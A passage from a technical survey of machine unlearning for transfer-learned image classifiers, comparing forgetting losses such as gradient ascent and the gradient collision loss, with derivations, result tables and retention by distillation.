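| 100 | 0.99 | 100 |

Adding the next term worsens the second result to −9,900, because the series $\rho - \rho^2 + \rho^3 - \dots$ converges only when $\rho$ is below 1. An expansion in $1/\rho$, which is 0.01 here, would converge, but it starts from the model trained on the source alone and describes how 500 target images shift that model. The owner needs to know about the model trained on the target alone.

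The formula also doesn't hold for models trained in stages. It assumes that $\theta^*$ minimizes the combined loss on both datasets, but a transfer-learned model finishes its training on the target data alone. If fine-tuning has converged, the gradient of the target loss is already zero, as it would be for the retrained model. The remaining influence of the source data is then in which minimum the network reached, and a formula that assumes the original and retrained models are close together can't describe that.

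Another result from Huang and colleagues does not depend on the ratio. Near a minimum of the retain loss, many small changes to the weights raise the forget loss by the same amount, and the one that raises the retain loss least points along $H_r^{-1}\nabla L_f$. The plain forget gradient is usually a worse direction. For example, suppose a model has two weights, the retain loss curves 100 times more sharply along one than along the other, and the forget gradient is equal in both. For the same increase in forget loss, following the plain gradient then raises the retain loss about 25 times as much as following $H_r^{-1}\nabla L_f$. Their experiments remove selected images, and they mention removing a whole task across all images only as another possible setting.

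### Raising the loss on the forget set

Descent-ascent combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue that both ascent alone and descent-ascent often move a model away from one retrained without the forget set, because the forget and retain sets are statistically related.

Their simplest case is a random forget set $\mathcal{F}$, where the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten examples, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{F}}$, should be close to its test accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{T}}$. Their lemma limits the probability that the two differ by $\epsilon$ or more:

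$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{T}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathcal{F}}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|\mathcal{F}|\epsilon^2}.$$

For 5,000 forgotten images and a gap of three percentage points, the right-hand side is $2e^{-9}$, or about 1 in 4,000. If the retrained model scores 94.67 percent on test images, it almost certainly scores between 91.7 and 97.7 percent on the forget set. A method that lowers forget-set accuracy to 50 percent probably harms accuracy on test images too.

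In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that most runs of ascent and descent-ascent either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. For one forget set, some runs of descent-ascent came closer to the retrained model without breaking the network, but those runs used about a quarter as much computation as full retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data.

The lemma does not apply to a source task, because the forget set is all of CIFAR-100 rather than a random sample of the combined training data, and a model trained only on the target task would not be expected to do well on it. Part of the owner's goal is to make the network fail on the source task, so this objection to ascent does not hold when the forget set is dissimilar.

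Their logistic regression example carries over better, because it concerns features that the two sets share. In its simplest version each training example has only one feature, which always points towards the correct label. Let $r$ be the share of retained examples with a given feature, $s$ the share of forgotten examples with it, and $w$ the weight that the model gives it. Retraining minimizes $r e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Setting the slope to zero gives

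$$w e^{w} = r/\lambda.$$

For the model trained on all the data, the share in the combined data replaces $r$. For descent-ascent, $r - s$ replaces $r$, because the forget loss is subtracted.

The following table applies this to invented features, with 500 target images as the retain set, 50,000 source images as the forget set and $\lambda = 0.01$.

| Feature | Share of target | Share of source | Trained weight | Retrained weight | Where descent-ascent leads |
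|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 70% | 70% | 3.11 | 3.11 | 0 |
| Fur | 30% | 20% | 2.21 | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Petals | 0% | 10% | 1.74 | 0 | Falls without limit |

Edges are equally common in both datasets, so the trained weight is already right and descent-ascent moves it away from that value. For fur, retraining would raise the weight, but descent-ascent lowers it. Stopping early can't fix either case, because the first step already moves the weight in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set. For petals, descent-ascent starts in the right direction but continues past the correct value of zero, so someone has to know when to stop it.

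The owner of a transfer-learned model wants to keep the edge and fur features and lose the petal feature. Harm to shared features is therefore a problem whether we judge unlearning by this goal or by comparison with a retrained model. The example is much simpler than a real network, where one image has many features and each task has its own head.

A variant with partial overlap is closer to the case of two different tasks. Every retained example has the features $(1, \epsilon)$ and every forgotten one has $(\epsilon, 1)$, so $\epsilon$ measures how much they share. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues computed ranges of forget-set size and overlap in which descent-ascent moves the model the wrong way in both directions. These ranges apply only if retraining would not weaken the model on forgotten examples.

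A whole source task need not meet that condition. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and 100 source examples for each target example, the trained model gives target examples a score of 2.88 and source examples a score of 3.56. A higher score means a more confident correct answer. Retraining would give target examples 3.56 and source examples 2.85. The first step of descent-ascent correctly raises the target score and lowers the source score. But the combined loss has no minimum, so the procedure needs a stopping rule here too.

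Further training on the retain set can't always repair the damage. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small problem with 14 points, in which the model must forget two of four identical points. Ascent on those two cancels the influence of the two that should stay. The resulting model classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, while a retrained model gets 11, and later fine-tuning doesn't close the gap. Source and target images are not copies of each other, so this exact cancellation is unlikely for a source task. Fine-tuning could still get stuck in a worse minimum, because neural networks have many minima.

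Mavrothalassitis and colleagues criticize methods that deliberately worsen performance on the forget set. Their criticism excludes methods that estimate each example's influence and methods with proven deletion guarantees.

### Models trained in stages

The order in which a network learns its datasets also affects the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what they call local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. They asked whether such a method can, without information about the training order, make a model's predictions match those of the retrained model.

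They proved that it can't in general, using linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. Each stage fits its own data while staying close to the previous weights, so the two models end at slightly different points. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. If $\Delta_0$ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after $t$ steps is

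$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t \Delta_0, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U,$$

where $X_U$ holds the $k$ forget examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The difference grows because ascent on a squared error changes a prediction more the further it is from its label. If $M$ stretches some direction by 10 percent per step, a difference in that direction is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions diverge exponentially, but both should match the same fixed retrained model, so after enough steps at least one of them must be far from it.

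Yu and colleagues then tested whether the same effect appears in real language models within a few steps. They used five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and kept the other three in the same order. Then they unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two milder variants of it.

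In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. The most recently learned data was the slowest to be forgotten in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the larger models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the training stages. Some models whose predictions were nearly identical before unlearning still diverged.

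The training order also affected how far the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model one refusal and two wordings of the same unsafe answer, in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, but both did in the other two.

In transfer learning, a model learns the source task first and the target task last. The experiments suggest that this order makes source performance easier to lower than if the model had learned the source last, though none of them tested a source task in an image classifier. They also suggest that a forgetting method's settings, tuned on one model, may not work on another with a different training history.

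The proof covers only methods that use forget-set gradients alone. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use retained data, prepare for unlearning during training, or rely on certified procedures with more access to the model or data. The proof therefore does not cover Koh and colleagues' knowledge disposal, which trains on target data as well as source data. The theorem also concerns matching the retrained model, which is not the owner's goal in Koh and colleagues' setting.

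Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, found a related obstacle that doesn't depend on training order. Their forget-only methods receive only the trained model and the forget set. Consider a learner that returns the smallest number labeled positive. The datasets {3, 7} and {3, 90} both produce the model "3". If the owner deletes the 3, retraining gives 7 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same input in both cases, so it can't match retraining in both.

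The trained model would have to store more about its data to make such unlearning possible. For learners of this kind, Radić and colleagues proved that the information the model must store grows roughly in proportion to the number of deletions it must support. If the ordinary model stores 10 bits about its training set, supporting 100 deletions takes on the order of 1,000 bits. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, they proved that no useful forget-only method can give one finite guarantee that holds for all datasets, even for a single deletion.

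The alternative is to keep the retained data. This is a burden when they make up most of a huge training set, but an owner who unlearns the source task has to keep only the 500 target images, which are easy to store.

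## Losses that remove the source task

During knowledge disposal, Koh and colleagues train the transfer-learned model on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

The retaining loss, which the next section covers, keeps the model's predictions for the target classes close to those of the transfer-learned model. The forgetting loss uses source images and the source head. In the sum of the two losses, the weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value emphasizes forgetting more. Koh and colleagues designed a new forgetting loss and compared it with three simple ones from earlier unlearning work.

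### Three simple forgetting losses

Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the probability the network assigns to source class $k$ for source image $x$, and let $K$ be the number of source classes, which is 100 for CIFAR-100.

The first loss uses random labels. The owner replaces the label of each source image with a randomly chosen class $\tilde y$ and trains the network to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(\tilde y \mid x)\big].$$

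The uniform-output loss trains the network to give every class the same probability. It is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution $U$ and the network's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unif}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(U \,\|\, P)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log P(k \mid x)\Big].$$

If the owner draws new random labels at every step, the average random-label loss equals the uniform-output loss plus $\log K$, a constant that does not affect training. The two losses differ only if each image keeps the same wrong label throughout training, because the network can then memorize those labels.

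The third loss is the ordinary cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so that training raises the cross-entropy instead of lowering it. This is gradient ascent on the source data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label. It has no lowest value, since $\log P$ falls without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

### Why spoiling the last layer is enough

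All three losses depend on the features only through the output of the source head, which computes a logit $z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k$ for each class from the features $h$. If training sets every $w_k$ and $b_k$ to zero, every class gets a probability of 1 percent for any image. The uniform-output loss then reaches its minimum of zero, even though the features haven't changed.

The same zeroed head gives a random-label loss of $\log 100$, or 4.61. No network can do better on average if the labels change at every step. If they stay fixed, the network can reach a lower loss by memorizing them, which requires features that distinguish individual images but hardly requires forgetting anything.

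Reversing the signs of the head's weights is enough to raise cross-entropy, even if the features stay the same. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the other 99 classes have logits of 0. Reversing the signs changes the correct class's logit to −10 and gives a cross-entropy of 14.6. Doubling the reversed weights raises it to 24.6. *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* similarly explains that one class probability near zero is enough to make the divergence from the correct labels huge, and that changing a few neurons near the output can achieve this.

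The combined objective makes this shortcut more likely. Both heads use the same features, so changing the features can raise the retaining loss, while changing only the source head does not affect it.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied this shortcut for single classes. They assumed that the original network had trained until all the features of a class equaled their average and the head's weights for that class pointed in the same direction as the average. They proved that if the features stay fixed, raising the cross-entropy of one class reverses the direction of its weights, so the network mislabels every training image of that class.

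They also trained only the last layer of real networks. When they used random labels to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes, last-layer training left 2.32 percent accuracy on those classes and 74.09 percent on the other ninety. Training the whole network gave 0.00 and 72.19 percent, so by these scores, changing the features brought almost no benefit.

Training the whole network also often left the features usable. After random-label forgetting of one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues froze the features and trained a new linear head on all ten classes. It recognized 92.49 percent of the forgotten class, compared with 94.02 percent for the original network. When they instead forgot the class by raising cross-entropy, combined with a retaining loss, the figure was only 67.09 percent, so this loss can damage features. That damage is a side effect, because the loss can reach a low value without it.

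When Koh and colleagues froze the source head so that the forgetting had to happen in the feature extractor, the three simple losses behaved much as before. They concluded that the losses then affected only the uppermost layers that could still change. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) also freezes the head, as a test for class unlearning, but there at least one earlier method did much worse.

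### Making gradients collide

The gradient collision loss takes a different approach. It tries to prevent learning one source image from helping with another.

Let $\ell_m$ and $\ell_n$ be the cross-entropy losses on two source images, and $g_m$ and $g_n$ their gradients. A training step on image $m$ changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_m$. For a small step, the loss on image $n$ changes almost linearly, so the first-order Taylor expansion gives

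$$\Delta \ell_n = \ell_n(\theta + \Delta\theta) - \ell_n(\theta) \approx g_n^\top \Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_m^\top g_n.$$

Learning image $m$ also lowers the loss on image $n$ if the inner product $g_m^\top g_n$ is positive, leaves it unchanged if the product is zero, and raises it if the product is negative.

In a network with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, the gradients on images $m$ and $n$ before disposal might be $g_m = (3, 1)$ and $g_n = (2, 2)$. Their inner product is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 = 8$, so a step on image $m$ lowers the loss on image $n$ by about 0.08. If disposal changes $g_n$ to $(-1, 3)$, the inner product becomes zero, and the step no longer lowers the loss on image $n$. It still lowers the loss on image $m$ by about $0.01 \times (3^2 + 1^2) = 0.10$, so the network can still memorize single images but no longer generalizes from one to the other.

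Other work applies the same approximation to one forgotten and one retained example. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses their inner product to measure how hard it is to forget the first while keeping the second. *UNO* (2025), a method for generative models, adds a penalty that pushes the average forget gradient and the average retain gradient towards a right angle. Koh and colleagues compare source images only with each other, so only the retaining loss protects the target task.

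The full gradient collision loss is the average inner product over all pairs of source images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{gc} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{m<n} g_m^\top g_n.$$

With $\bar g$ for the average gradient and $V$ for the average squared distance of the gradients from it, some algebra turns this into

$$\mathcal{L}_{gc} = \|\bar g\|^2 - \frac{V}{N-1}.$$

For 50,000 images, the second term is very small unless the gradients are huge, so the loss is almost exactly the squared length of the average source gradient. A relearning run on the source data would follow this gradient first, and lowering the loss leaves it little slope to follow.

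The formula also explains why spoiling the head doesn't satisfy this loss. If the features stay fixed, cross-entropy has a single lowest level as a function of the head's weights, and its slope is zero only there. A zeroed or reversed head is far from that level, so the slope back towards a good head is large. For a zeroed head and equally common classes, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)(s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}),$$

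again ignoring the small second term. Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average inner product between the features of two images from the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the same for two different classes. The loss stays positive as long as images of one class have more similar features than images of different classes. To bring it to zero without restoring the head, training must change the features.

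### Four chunks and their cost

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and so about 1.25 billion pairs. Koh and colleagues work with random batches of 128 images instead. They divide each batch into four chunks of 32, average the gradients within each chunk, and use the inner products between the four averages. Four chunks form six pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{gc} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{m<n} \bar g_m^\top \bar g_n.$$

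Each inner product between two chunks is an average over $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs of images. The six inner products cover 6,144 of the 8,128 pairs in the batch, leaving out only pairs of images from the same chunk.

To lower this loss, training needs its gradient, which is the gradient of an expression that already contains gradients. This brings in second derivatives. With $H_m$ for the Hessian of the loss on chunk $m$, the gradient of one inner product is

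$$\nabla(\bar g_m^\top \bar g_n) = H_m \bar g_n + H_n \bar g_m.$$

Six pairs would need 12 such products. But $H_m$ appears once with each of the other three chunks, so the three products can be combined:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{gc} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{m=1}^{4} H_m \sum_{n \neq m} \bar g_n.$$

This leaves one Hessian-vector product per chunk. ResNet-18, the 18-layer image network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. We can get the product without computing the Hessian by treating the vector $v = \sum_{n \ne m} \bar g_n$ as a constant and taking the gradient of the single number $\bar g_m^\top v$, which takes about as long as one more ordinary gradient computation. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of chunks rather than its square, and each graphics processor can handle one chunk.

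### What the printed code minimizes

Koh and colleagues' pseudocode includes each processor's own chunk in a sum that, by their definition, should include only the other three. Each processor computes the gradient of its own chunk, gathers all four gradients, and takes the inner product of its own gradient with their sum.

With the four processors' results added together and constant factors ignored, the printed code lowers

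$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|\sum_m \bar g_m\Big\|^2 = \sum_{m<n} \bar g_m^\top \bar g_n + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m \|\bar g_m\|^2.$$

The first term is the one in the definition, and the second penalizes the size of each chunk's gradient. The table below gives both versions for two chunks.

| Chunk gradients | Definition | Printed code |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (2, 2) | 8 | 17 |
| (3, 1) and (−1, 3) | 0 | 10 |
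| (3, 1) and (−2, 2) | −4 | 5 |
| (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Koh and colleagues point out that the value from the definition can fall below zero, and it rewards gradients that oppose each other. The printed version is never negative. The gradients in the last row point in the same directions as those in the first row but are a tenth as long, and the printed version gives them a far better score than long gradients at a right angle.

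To match the definition, an engineer has to subtract the chunk's own gradient from the sum. If the experiments used the code as printed, some of their effect may come from shrinking the gradients rather than turning them. Koh and colleagues say that doing both works better in practice.

### When the source gradients vanish

Source gradients can be small even when the network has forgotten nothing. If the network predicts the correct label of every source training image with a probability near 1, every source gradient is close to zero, and so is the gradient collision loss. The loss is therefore almost as low for a network that remembers the source data perfectly as for one whose features retain no information about the source classes.

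This could happen in practice, because ResNet-18 can fit all the CIFAR-100 training images. Disposal may start near such a state, since the network has just been pre-trained on those images and briefly fine-tuned on 500 others. Raised cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because a perfect fit gives that loss its worst value.

Koh and colleagues' runs did not end at a perfect fit to the source data, since their main unlearned network classified only 2.41 percent of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. As the loss is defined, opposing gradients give negative values, so a perfect fit is not the lowest point, but in the printed code the lowest value is zero and a perfect fit reaches it. If the runs used the printed code, something else, perhaps the retaining loss or the high learning rate, would have had to move the network away from that fit. An owner can rule out this failure by checking that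 the ordinary cross-entropy on the source training images is high after disposal.

### Results on three pairs of tasks

Koh and colleagues tested the four losses with ResNet-18 on three source–target pairs, choosing $\lambda$ for each loss to make the target accuracies similar. They measured relearning accuracy on part of the source data and on two other tasks. All figures are in percent. The fractions give the share of each training set used, and "collision" means the gradient collision loss.

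| Source → target | Accuracy on | Target-only | Transfer-learned | Random labels | Uniform outputs | Raised cross-entropy | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → 1% of CIFAR-10 | Target | 35.12 | 70.93 | 69.00 | 71.41 | 71.17 | 68.96 |
| | Relearning, 10% of CIFAR-100 | 27.67 | 68.10 | 53.94 | 55.06 | 60.92 | 43.57 |
| | Relearning, 10% of STL-10 | 41.90 | 65.25 | 62.25 | 64.08 | 65.16 | 57.78 |
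| | Relearning, 1% of house numbers | 31.33 | 61.97 | 65.98 | 69.63 | 71.10 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-100 → 10% of STL-10 | Target | 39.58 | 63.45 | 62.47 | 63.04 | 60.86 | 61.53 |
| | Relearning, 10% of CIFAR-100 | 27.76 | 68.15 | 56.88 | 55.67 | 57.75 | 45.16 |
| | Relearning, 1% of CIFAR-10 | 36.94 | 72.12 | 70.21 | 69.57 | 67.97 | 61.19 |
| | Relearning, 1% of house numbers | 33.85 | 60.82 | 67.24 | 67.22 | 70.47 | 56.63 |
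| TinyImageNet → 10% of CIFAR-100 | Target | 25.16 | 55.99 | 53.79 | 54.79 | 53.96 | 54.35 |
| | Relearning, 6% of TinyImageNet | 17.16 | 39.12 | 29.20 | 28.00 | 27.20 | 26.40 |
| | Relearning, 10% of STL-10 | 45.44 | 67.71 | 65.81 | 64.21 | 64.94 | 62.83 |
| | Relearning, 1% of CIFAR-10 | 40.82 | 72.08 | 67.40 | 68.60 | 68.21 | 64.18 |

In the first experiment, the gradient collision loss lowered relearning accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68.10 to 43.57 percent, while random labels, the best of the simple losses, lowered it to 53.94 percent. The comparison is fair because the two losses' target accuracies differ by only 0.04 points. Uniform outputs and raised cross-entropy kept over two points more target accuracy, so a small part of gradient collision's lead over them may come from a different balance between forgetting the source task and keeping the target task.

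The target-only model, at 27.67 percent, was 40.43 points below the transfer-learned model. The gradient collision loss closed 24.53 points (61 percent) of that gap, leaving a head start of about 16 points on the source task. Random labels closed 35 percent. Target accuracy fell by about two points in both cases, so the models kept nearly all of their gain on the target task.

The network kept more of its advantage on other tasks than on the source task. On STL-10, the gradient collision loss closed 32 percent of the gap and random labels closed 13 percent. Some of that gap has to remain, since most STL-10 classes are also target classes. On house numbers, which have little in common with the target, the gradient collision loss closed only 20 percent. The remaining advantage is a problem for a company that wants to stop competitors from using its network for unrelated products.

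On house numbers, using any of the three simple losses was worse than using none, because each made the network a better starting point than the transfer-learned model, by 4 to 9 points. One possible reason is that the losses disrupted upper layers that had specialized in the source classes but left the more general early layers intact, so a new task could make better use of the early layers.

With STL-10 as the target, the gradient collision loss closed 57 percent of the gap on CIFAR-100, 31 percent on CIFAR-10 and 16 percent on house numbers. The best simple loss on CIFAR-100, uniform outputs, closed 31 percent of the gap on that dataset.

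The gradient collision loss nearly loses its advantage over raised cross-entropy when TinyImageNet is the source. It closed 58 percent of the gap on the source task, while raised cross-entropy closed 54 percent, a difference of 0.80 points in accuracy. With 10,000 test images, random variation in the images alone gives this difference a standard error of up to about 0.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The lead was larger on the other two tasks in that experiment, at 1.4 and 3.2 points.

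The ranking of the simple losses also varies between experiments. Raised cross-entropy was the weakest of the three on source relearning in both experiments with CIFAR-100 as the source, but the strongest with TinyImageNet. Three pairs of small datasets are too few to show which loss would work best on another pair.

Disposal also takes more computation than pre-training did, because it makes 90 passes over the source data and the gradient collision loss adds a second gradient computation to every step. A company with hundreds of millions of private images would in effect pay for pre-training twice. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small to medium datasets and networks, and that there could be a better way to combine the two losses than adding them.

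### Angle, size and overfitting

To find out whether the angle between gradients matters on its own, Koh and colleagues tried a normalized variant that divides each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients. This leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ngc} = \frac{1}{\binom{c}{2}} \sum_{m<n} \frac{\bar g_m^\top \bar g_n}{\|\bar g_m\|\,\|\bar g_n\|},$$

where $c$ is the number of chunks. For the gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2), the cosine is 0.89. It is still 0.89 after both shrink to a tenth of their length, although the ordinary inner product falls from 8 to 0.08.

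The normalized variant gave a worse balance between target accuracy and relearning accuracy than the gradient collision loss and all three simple losses. Changing the direction of the gradients was therefore not enough, and their size mattered too. Taylor's approximation predicts this, because how much one image helps with another depends on the whole inner product. This also makes the extra size penalty in the printed code more important, since the experiments don't show how much of the success came from it.

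In another test, Koh and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as both the source and the target. They trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus the gradient collision loss, and varied the weight on the collision loss. They also measured the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature of the loss over all the model's parameters.

| Weight of the gradient collision loss | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Trace of the Hessian |
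|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 76.13 | 66.2 |
| 0.10 | 100.00 | 72.18 | 226.2 |
| 0.15 | 100.00 | 71.12 | 314.4 |

All three networks fitted every training image, but the ones trained with the gradient collision loss did worse on new images. This matches the derivation, which predicts that the network can learn each image separately but that learning one image helps it less with the others. Koh and colleagues describe the loss as favoring overfitted solutions.

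The drop of five points is modest, although the network was being trained both to learn and to resist learning the same task. The total curvature rose almost fivefold, and strong curvature can also make later fine-tuning harder, as a later section discusses. The test also suggests that if target images resemble source images, a loss that stops the network from generalizing across the source may harm the target task.

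### Later losses for whole tasks and domains

Later methods for forgetting whole tasks or domains use other kinds of models, and many of their results are accuracies measured right after unlearning. These results can't be ranked against Koh and colleagues' relearning accuracies, but they show where the simple losses fail.

Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, wanted a model to stop recognizing objects in one visual style, such as paintings, but still recognize them in others, such as photographs. They began with the uniform-output loss on the unwanted style and cross-entropy on the rest. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in several styles, the model still recognized about 60 percent of the images in the unwanted style.

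In Koh and colleagues' main experiment, the same kind of loss reduced source accuracy to 2.74 percent. The separate source head probably explains the difference, because it makes the shortcut possible. Paintings and photographs of cars share the class "car", so spoiling the output for one also harms the other.

Kawamura and colleagues added a loss that pushes the features of different styles apart and a component that adapts the model's input to each image. Together, these reduced accuracy on the forgotten style to about 36 percent, while accuracy on the other styles fell from 79.96 to 77.93 percent. On a second collection, Mini DomainNet, accuracy fell from about 51 to 27 percent on the forgotten style, but also by almost seven points on the others. Source and target data that already differ in content may need less separation.

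Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, asked whether a model that forgets a style for some classes also forgets it for classes absent from the unlearning data. They raised the cross-entropy on the unwanted style and changed only the weights that mattered most for it. When the unlearning data covered half of the classes or fewer, training reached what they call a "lazy" minimum. The seen classes moved just across the decision boundary, but the style's structure stayed largely intact, so the model still recognized the style in unseen classes.

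Their added loss acts on the features directly. For each forgotten image with features $z_f$, it finds the most similar retained image of a different class, with features $z_r$, and pulls the two together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{confuse}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\max_{y_r \neq y_f} s(z_f, z_r) - m\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $m$ is the desired similarity, $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty rises as $s$ falls below $m$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A second term keeps retained images of a class closer to each other than to forgotten images of that class. Like the gradient collision loss, this loss can't reach a low value through changes to the head alone. But applied to a source task, it would pull 50,000 source images towards the features of 500 target images, which could make the classes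 the owner wants to keep harder to tell apart.

Sasaki and colleagues applied Koh and colleagues' weighted sum to language models, computing the uniform-output loss on text that the model itself generated. In their largest medicine-only model, with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.27 to 0.37 percent. On easy four-choice science questions it fell only from 76.30 to 47.85 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Many of the general questions that the method failed to suppress concerned health or biology, which are close to the medical data. A source task that resembles the target may survive in the same way. Fine-tuning also brought back much of the suppressed behavior, the same weakness that the uniform-output loss had in Koh and colleagues' image networks.

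Michaud and colleagues used a loss that needs no source data. They trained their bit-counting network on the subtasks they wanted to keep and added a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. The penalty could shrink weights used only for the other subtasks because the loss on the kept subtasks didn't depend on them. After this training, they couldn't recover the unwanted subtasks, however many neurons they removed. The penalty is attractive for removing a source task because it acts inside the network, but their subtasks were artificial and far smaller than an image dataset. With only 500 target images, it might also remove features that the target task needs for new images.

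Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, designed their method to slow relearning, which is also the purpose of the gradient collision loss. They measure the delay by adding up, over a relearning run, how far the loss on the forgotten data remains above its final value. If $\nabla_r$ and $\nabla_f$ are the gradients on the retained and forgotten data, each unlearning step computes

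$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}} - \eta \nabla_r + c\,\eta \nabla_f,$$

where $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is a fresh set of random weights and $c$ sets the strength of the ascent. The step therefore combines raised cross-entropy with a small move towards an untrained network. Unlike changes to the head, this move affects every layer. Tran and Woo forget part of a dataset and continue training on the rest, which can repair the retained abilities. A few hundred target images would give much less help with repairs.

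Another way to remove a whole task is to subtract its task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning on the task minus its weights before. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) often takes the vector from a different model. In its experiments, subtraction at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.04 points on the unwanted task and 1.00 point on CIFAR-100. At full strength, the drops were 35.22 and 4.55 points. Increasing the strength from two to four times the vector lowered accuracy on the unwanted task only from 15.4 to 7.3 percent, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 58.9 to 34.2 percent. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) improves this trade-off with a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the vectors of different tasks more nearly perpendicular. With the penalty, subtraction removed another 10.18 points of accuracy on the unwanted task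 in one large model.

Subtraction works here because the unwanted task came last, on top of a capable general model. A source task comes first. With $\theta_0$ for the random starting weights and $\theta_{pre}$ for the weights after pre-training, its vector is $\theta_{pre} - \theta_0$. Subtracting this from the transfer-learned model gives

$$\theta_{tl} - (\theta_{pre} - \theta_0) = \theta_0 + (\theta_{tl} - \theta_{pre}),$$

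which is a random network plus a small update that was meant for a trained one. The target task would almost certainly be lost as well.

The timing of a simple loss can matter as much as its form. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used plain gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge in language models, but applied it during pre-training, alternating it with ordinary training on text with the medical content filtered out. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach the performance of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. Unlearning applied after pre-training was less resistant. An owner who pre-trains on the source task to improve the target can't do the same, because the network has to learn the source before the target can benefit.

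## Keeping the target task during forgetting

A forgetting loss changes features that the target task also uses, so disposal needs a second loss that preserves the target head's predictions. Koh and colleagues' main experiment has too few target images, 500 in total and 50 per class, for ordinary cross-entropy to do this.

Cross-entropy on training images shows only whether the network labels those images correctly. ResNet-18 can easily memorize 500 images. Once it has, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, whether the network recognizes 71 percent of new images or 35 percent. If the forgetting loss destroys the features for fur, the network can memorize its 50 cat pictures in some other way, so the cross-entropy hardly rises even though the network now fails on new cats.

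Disposal also lasts long enough for this to happen. If each step of its 90 passes over the source data used equal numbers of source and target images, the network would process each target image 9,000 times, compared with 30 times during fine-tuning.

### Distillation on source images

Koh and colleagues use the source images for retention as well as forgetting. They keep a frozen copy of the transfer-learned model as a teacher and run each batch of source images through both the teacher and the model they are unlearning. The retaining loss is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the target classes:

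$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_t(\cdot \mid x; \theta_{tl}) \,\|\, P_t(\cdot \mid x; \theta)\big)\Big],$$

where $P_t$ is the output of the target head.

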